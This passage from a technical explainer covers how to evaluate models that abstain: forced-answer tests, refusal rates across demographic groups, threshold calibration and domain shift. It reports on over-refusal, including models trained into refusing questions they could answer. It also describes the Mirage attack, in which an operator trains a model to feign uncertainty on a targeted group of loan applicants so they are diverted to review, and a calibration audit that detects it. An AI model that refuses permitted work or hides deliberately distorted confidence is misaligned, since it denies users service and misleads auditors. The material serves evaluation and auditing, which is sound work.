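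Choe and colleagues show that random abstention lets us estimate a classifier's accuracy on all cases instead of only bounding it. Suppose a classifier gets every case right in one half of the data and 80% right in the other. It answers the whole first half but only a random fifth of the second. Out of 100 cases, it answers 60 and gets 58 right, an accuracy of 97%. The bounds on its accuracy over all 100 cases are 58% and 98%. Counting each answer from the second half five times gives 50 + 40 = 90 right out of 100, which is its true accuracy.

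As with logged choices, this correction fails for any kind of case that the classifier always skips. Choe and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors require vendors to give every case at least a small chance of being answered. The test cases must also be held out from training.

### Forced-answer tests

A language model that writes "I don't know" has no hidden answer to reveal, so the evaluator has to ask again. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, do this in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, they repeat only the refused questions, with ten worked examples and an instruction always to answer. A second refusal counts as wrong. If the model gets a share f of the skipped questions right, its overall accuracy is:

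ca + (1 − c)f

In the 100-question example, f is 0.30 and overall accuracy is 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66.

The evaluator can compare f, the model's accuracy when forced to answer the questions it skipped, with the answering threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, a model that gets 30% of these questions right was probably right to skip most of them, while one that gets 80% right is skipping too much. Comparing f with the original model's accuracy on the same questions shows whether ability has changed. If accuracy has fallen from 30% to 10%, the model has become worse at the questions it skips. By contrast, the collapsed models that Che and colleagues tested still got 94–97% right when forced to answer.

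Pan and colleagues also use the two passes to estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to difficulty. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of questions and had an index of 0.52, while GPT-4.1 refused 6% and had an index of 0.28. A model can therefore refuse often and still be relatively good at selecting which questions to refuse.

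The index is also fairly stable when a prompt makes a model more cautious. Across four prompts, its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 39% for the refusal rate. If coverage falls during training but the index stays steady, the model has probably become more cautious without getting worse at choosing what to skip.

Forcing a model to answer can overstate its ability, because guessing alone gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. It can also understate the model's ability if the model doesn't follow the instruction or reasons less well under an unfamiliar prompt. Requiring the legal model to put its answer first would avoid the length limit, but would also prevent it from reasoning before it answers.

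Pan and colleagues checked their pairs of prompts on questions that the model answered under both prompts. The two answers were either both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. This is limited evidence because the check leaves out the refused questions, and high agreement is easy to reach when most answers are wrong. Two unrelated sets of answers, each 10% right, would agree in this sense 82% of the time. A useful control is to apply the prompt that forces an answer to questions that the model already answers without it. If accuracy drops on those questions, the prompt itself is causing some of the errors.

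### Which cases a model skips

Average coverage can conceal a pattern, so an evaluator should also calculate coverage by difficulty, topic and group. The untrained model's accuracy gives a rough measure of difficulty. In Sahoo and Shenk's results, the trained model slightly favoured easier tasks, answering 25 of the 160 questions from the eight tasks where the untrained model did best and 10 of the 160 from the other tasks. But on the task where the untrained model got 85% right, coverage fell from 100% to 10%. A model that skipped only questions it was unsure about would have kept answering those. Differences in coverage between topics can also arise without selective behaviour, since some topics may need longer responses and hit the token limit more often.

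Refusal rates can differ widely between demographic groups. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six models that interpret images refused to answer across five such groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, which was too rare to analyse in detail.

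A raw gap in refusal rates between groups can come from the mix of prompts. Suppose a model refuses 80% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If half of the prompts about one group are toxic and a fifth of those about another are, the model's overall refusal rates are 42.5% and 20%. Comparing the groups separately on toxic and harmless prompts would show that the model treats them alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that such differences in mix had inflated some refusal figures. After it adjusted for them, gaps of up to 1.16 percentage points remained for Llama-3-8B and up to 2.16 for Teuken.

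Chance also produces gaps between groups, so an evaluator who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used chi-square tests to check whether the gaps could be due to chance, and found higher refusal rates for several marginalised groups. Its prompts asked for harmful content about each group, so a higher refusal rate meant more protection, though it would mean worse service on harmless questions.

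Evaluators should check accuracy by group as well as coverage. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups even as it raises average accuracy.

### Matched pairs and control runs

An evaluator can test whether a particular feature triggers skipping by writing pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models the same tasks with and without an instruction to adopt a persona from a particular social group. With a persona, the models wrongly refused 14.7% of the time on average, much more often than without one. The effect varied greatly between models. With a Black persona, some never refused and others refused 40% of the time.

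Only pairs in which the model behaves differently with and without the feature carry information about the trigger. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the model refuses only the version with the feature in 30 and only the version without it in 10. If the feature had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

The feature may still not be the cause of the gap. Adding any persona makes the prompt longer and stranger, so the evaluator also needs to test a neutral persona. Changing a detail can also make the question harder. A model may know less about Maltese contract law than French, and be right to skip more questions about it. Making the model answer both versions would show whether difficulty explains the gap.

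Matched pairs can show what triggers a refusal, but not which part of the training caused it. To find the cause, the developer has to train again with one part of the reward changed, as in the Skywork team's comparison of masking rules. For the legal model, an obvious control would remove only the length reward. If coverage then stayed high, the length reward would be the likely cause of the collapse. Sahoo and Shenk's original run took about four hours on a single processor, so such a test would take little compute at that scale.

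Control runs can mislead in two ways. Two runs with the same reward can differ by chance, so a fair comparison needs several runs with each reward. Sahoo and Shenk made only one run. Removing one component of the reward also changes the influence of the others. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so if length no longer contributes to that deviation, citations and legal terms may have more effect on each update.

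A change to the reward can also be too small to reveal anything. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about 2 points less than a typical response from late in training. If an evaluator added a bonus of 0.5 for correct answers as a control, short correct answers would still score lower than typical responses, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that rewarding correctness makes no difference.

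### When an operator misuses abstention

Sometimes an operator wants a model to abstain on certain people. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) describe a lender that avoids openly rejecting a group by labelling its members "uncertain" and sending them through a slow review. To show that this would work, they built an attack called Mirage, which trains the model normally on most cases. On the targeted cases, it trains the model to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with slightly more on the correct one.

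One test of the Mirage attack used a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay. The attack targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data, and was meant to lower the model's confidence on them to about 60%. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the attack. But a lender that automated only decisions with at least 80% confidence would send nearly all of these applicants to review.

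Confidential Guardian tests for a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. An auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes and checks the model's calibration at each level of confidence. In the loan test, the attack raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.009 to 0.029, and the gap in the targeted range of confidence was 0.11.

The operator could report false confidences or refuse to hand over the model. The system therefore uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove the calculation is correct without revealing the model. Checking 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes for the loan model and nearly four days for a model that estimates age from photographs.

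Poor calibration often has an innocent cause, such as a change in the population since training. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failed audit should lead to further investigation but doesn't prove misuse. The auditor could look at who falls into the suspicious range and how accurate the withheld predictions are. If the model is correct for 94% of a group but keeps sending its members to review, the auditor could ask the operator to explain why.

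The audit can also fail to detect misuse if the reference cases include too few of the targeted people. A random sample of 1,000 loan applicants would contain only about 22 of them. An operator could also corrupt the training data so that the model actually becomes worse at judging the group. Its low confidence would then be accurate and the calibration check could pass, although comparing accuracy between groups might still reveal the damage.

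## What happens on held-out cases

An evaluator can test a selective model on held-out cases in three ways. A same-rule test uses new cases from the same source and lets the model skip as many as it normally would, which estimates the coverage and accuracy users will see if conditions stay the same. A forced-answer test measures the model's ability on all of those cases, including the ones it would skip. A shift test uses cases from somewhere else, such as another hospital, topic or year, and checks whether the model still withholds the answers most likely to be wrong.

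A model can do well on the same-rule test and badly on the forced-answer test because its selection rule removes the same kinds of case from every new sample, however large. Chalkidis tested futures-trading classifiers on successive six-month periods, each time training only on earlier data. The most accurate up/down classifier was right 56.5% of the time when it predicted only 38% of price moves, but 53.7% when it had to predict them all. Its accuracy on the moves it skipped was therefore about 51.9%, little better than chance. Similarly, the Skywork team's masked models improved on finished responses at 8K tokens but had no advantage at 32K, where most responses could finish.

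### Selection on noise

Skipping hard questions also raises accuracy on new cases, because the same kinds of questions are hard there too. But if a developer selects whatever happened to do well in one sample, the gain can disappear in the next sample.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 trading rules whose true average profit is zero. Each rule's measured profit contains a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1%, so the best tenth of the measurements lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above zero. The average of that tenth is the height of the standard normal curve at 1.28, which is 0.1755, divided by 0.10, or about 1.75 standard deviations. The best hundred rules therefore show an average profit of about 1.75%, but their average profit on new data is zero.

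Usually some rules really are better than others. If the true edges follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation n, a rule's expected true edge is its measured edge multiplied by:

s² / (s² + n²)

With s at 0.5% and n at 1%, the best tenth have an average edge of 1.96% in the sample and 0.39% on new data. Four times as much data would halve the noise, and the best tenth would then average 1.24% in the sample and 0.62% on new data. The selection would be better even though its edge in the sample would be smaller.

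The same thing can happen when a developer chooses which topics a chatbot should answer. Suppose the chatbot's true accuracy is 70% on each of 1,000 topics, and the developer tests it with 25 questions per topic. The best-scoring tenth of the topics will average about 85% on the test. If the chatbot answers questions only on those topics, its accuracy on new questions will still be 70%, but it will cover only a tenth of the topics.

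Held-out data stops protecting against this once someone uses it to make a choice. With slippage of 0.3 ticks, the highest of Chalkidis's 64 Sharpe ratios on the test data was 0.57. An investor who picked that strategy for its score would need unused data from another period to find out how good it was.

### Setting a threshold

Choosing an answering threshold on the training data causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer wants 80% coverage and sets the threshold so that 80% of the training cases clear it. The network has memorised many of those cases, so its confidence on them is unusually high. Perhaps only 65% of new cases clear the same threshold, and a larger share of those answers are wrong than on the training cases, so the model misses its targets for both coverage and risk.

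A calibration set, made up of cases that the network did not train on, removes this bias. The developer finds the confidence that 80% of these cases exceed and uses it as the cut-off. Some random error remains. With n calibration cases and a target coverage of c, coverage on new cases has a standard deviation of about:

√(c(1 − c) / n)

At 80% coverage, the standard error of coverage is 4 percentage points for 100 cases and 1.3 points for 1,000. Coverage is about as likely to fall below the target as above it, so even a sound procedure that targets the minimum coverage misses it roughly half the time.

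Pugnana and colleagues found about this many misses in their 2024 benchmark. On two-class problems, each of their 18 methods reached the target coverage in only 40–57% of tests. Most misses were small. When they allowed a shortfall of two percentage points, the best method passed 98% of the tests. A developer who needs 80% coverage should therefore aim a little higher. With 1,000 calibration cases, a target of 82% gives about a 95% chance of reaching 80%.

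### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

A limit on the error rate needs more care, because a sample may contain fewer errors than usual by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, deal with this through an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR). The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled cases, a maximum error rate r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then works as follows:

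1. Sort the cases by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one, so that the classifier answers the more confident half.
2. Count the n answered cases and the k errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate. This is the rate at which a sample of n cases would contain k or fewer errors with probability δ/⌈log₂ m⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise, raise it. Each move halves the range left to search.
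5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

The equation for b in the third step is:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. Dividing δ by the number of rounds keeps the total chance of a false bound below δ.

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled cases, with r* at 10% and δ at 5%. The search takes ten rounds, so each bound may fail with probability 0.5%. In the first round, the classifier answers 500 cases and gets 20 wrong. The measured error rate is 4% and the bound is 6.8%, so the algorithm lowers the threshold. In the second round, the classifier answers 750 cases and gets 60 wrong. The measured error rate of 8% is under the 10% limit, but the bound of 10.9% is over it, so the algorithm raises the threshold to one at which the classifier answers 625 cases.

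Geifman and El-Yaniv applied SGR to CIFAR-10 with an error limit of 1% and δ at 0.1%. They set the threshold on about 5,000 images that the network had not trained on, and tested it on another 5,000. The network answered on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Across 38 such tests on three image datasets, the measured error never exceeded the limit.

These results show that a calibrated threshold transfers well to similar images, but they are weaker evidence for the 99.9% guarantee. In the CIFAR-10 example, the network made about 31 errors on the 3,900 calibration images it answered. The formula then gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper lists 0.99%. The published thresholds therefore seem too loose for the guarantee.

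The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and all future cases come independently from one distribution. It also covers only the average over answered cases, so one group can have a much higher error rate than the limit.

SGR can also fail to find a suitable threshold. Pugnana and colleagues set a strict limit on the error rate, one-tenth of the rate from always guessing the most common class. The best method's error rate averaged about 0.3 times this limit, but the worst method's averaged three times the limit. One likely reason for the high error rates is that SGR returns a threshold even when none meets the limit, so the user has to check the bound returned with it. Strict limits also need a lot of data. With 1,000 labelled cases and δ at 0.1%, a classifier would have to answer at least 917 of them without error to certify a 1% error rate.

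### Cases from a different distribution

A threshold can fail on unfamiliar cases because the model is too confident about them. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested BERT, a small language model trained to answer questions about passages from the SQuAD dataset. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from another dataset, such as one of trivia or news questions. The table gives the highest coverage at which the model reached each level of accuracy, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets.

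| How the system ranks answers | Coverage at 80% accuracy (%) | Coverage at 90% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The calibrator is a separate classifier that uses the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with the model's five highest probabilities, to predict whether the answer is right. Training it on examples from a third dataset improved it, even though the unfamiliar test questions came from other datasets. But all the methods still ranked answers far from perfectly. Kamath and colleagues found each cut-off using the test questions, so the table measures only how well the system ranked its answers. A cut-off chosen in advance on SQuAD would probably also have missed the accuracy target.

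Pugnana and colleagues tested a more extreme shift by showing image classifiers pictures made of random pixels. An ideal classifier would reject all of them, but no method did so on every dataset. The best method rejected images when ten networks disagreed. When calibrated for 70% coverage on normal images, it still classified 15% of the random ones. On one dataset of cell images, most methods accepted nearly everything. Rabanser avoids training several networks by comparing predictions from checkpoints saved during a single training run.

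Developers can prepare the selection rule for some changes in the data. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, train the rule on artificially altered data and reward it for keeping cases where the model's stated confidence is accurate. On new kinds of alteration, this reduced their measure of calibration error by 18–25% compared with common baselines. The rule can keep a prediction that correctly gives a patient a 30% risk of lung cancer, while an ordinary selective classifier might answer only the obvious cases. Fisch and colleagues caution that the method is not guaranteed to work on changes unlike those in training.

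A small amount of data from the new setting may help more. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when a forecast would have an unusually large error, using features of the recent data such as trend and seasonality. They ranked errors within each series so that differences in scale wouldn't matter. On later data from the same collections, the model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.71–0.90 with the actual errors. The ranking got worse when they applied the model unchanged to another collection. Fine-tuning on 30% of the new collection's forecasting dates recovered much of the loss.

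### Language models on new topics

There is still little evidence on whether language models trained to abstain on some topics also abstain appropriately on new ones. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models mainly on mathematics problems, some of which lacked necessary information. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes a model state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. They tested the models on more of these problems and on questions about history, science, medicine and mathematics from other benchmarks.

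| Measure (%) | DeepSeek 14B, before → after | Qwen3 30B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained when information was missing | 18.6 → 88.5 | 21.1 → 72.4 |
| Answered when the question was answerable | 100 → 92.4 | 100 → 94.7 |
| Accuracy when answering answerable questions | 91.8 → 86.8 | 97.5 → 93.4 |
| Right answers among all answerable questions | 91.8 → 80.2 | 97.5 → 88.4 |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. Gu and colleagues don't report this figure, and they describe the loss on answerable questions as slight. But their accuracy figures evidently exclude refusals, since one intermediate version answered only 76.8% of the questions and still scored 89.0%. When refusals count as failures, the models lost about 12 and 9 percentage points.

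Reinforcement learning without the Judge-Then-Solve format did less damage to performance on answerable questions. It raised abstention on questions with missing information to 52.7% for DeepSeek and 63.6% for Qwen3, and both models still answered at least 99% of the answerable questions. With refusals counted as failures, DeepSeek got about 90% of the answerable questions right and Qwen3 about 95%. The better method therefore depends on how often users leave out essential information and how much harm an unsupported answer does.

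All these figures combine results on the familiar kind of problem with results on new topics, so they don't show how much of the improvement carried over to the new topics or whether the models refused too often on, say, medical questions. Gu and colleagues also trained each version only once. A model could learn to recognise that a question lacks information without learning to recognise that its own answer is probably wrong. The loss on new tasks is clearer for stated confidence, since Damani and colleagues' model was much less well calibrated outside its training data.

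### When abstention helps some groups more than others

Even when the distribution does not change, abstention can raise average accuracy but do little for the group with the lowest accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* reports tests on five datasets where a misleading cue usually accompanied the right answer. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the cue was a word such as "not". Reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 percentage points to 20.

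In CelebA, a set of photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as coverage fell. The paper explains this using the margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. A symmetric distribution of margins is "left-log-concave" if the logarithm of its cumulative distribution is concave below the mean, as it is for a normal distribution. For such distributions, the paper proves that raising the confidence cut-off never lowers a group's accuracy if that accuracy is at least 50% at full coverage, and never raises it if it is below 50% there.

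Suppose the margins in two groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1 and −0.25. If the model answers everything, it gets 84% right in the first group and 40% in the second. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 1, these figures become 96% and 32%. In the weaker group, confident mistakes are more common than confident right answers, so a higher cut-off removes a larger share of the right answers than of the mistakes.

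This can affect the people for whom a prediction matters most. In one of the five datasets, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

Training models to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss made accuracy more similar across groups when the models answered every case. Abstention then raised accuracy in the worst group too. This method needs group labels during training, which developers may not have.

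### What to report

A held-out evaluation should report at least the coverage, the accuracy on the cases the model answers, and the accuracy when the model has to answer every case, both overall and for each group. The table shows these figures for an invented test of 1,000 questions.

| | Questions | Coverage (%) | Accuracy when answering (%) | Accuracy with all answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
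| Group A | 800 | 70 | 92.5 | 78.0 |
| Group B | 200 | 40 | 70.0 | 52.0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 64 | 89.7 | 72.8 |

The 89.7% figure doesn't show that the model declines 60% of group B's questions and answers 30% of the rest incorrectly. The model is also much weaker on group B when it has to answer every question (last column), so lowering the threshold would give that group more answers but not reliable ones.

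Group B's accuracy when answering is based on only 80 answers, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 59% to 79%. The evaluator should state which data were used to choose the threshold and report cases from a new source in separate rows. If those cases made up a tenth of the test and accuracy on them fell from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy would drop only to 86%.
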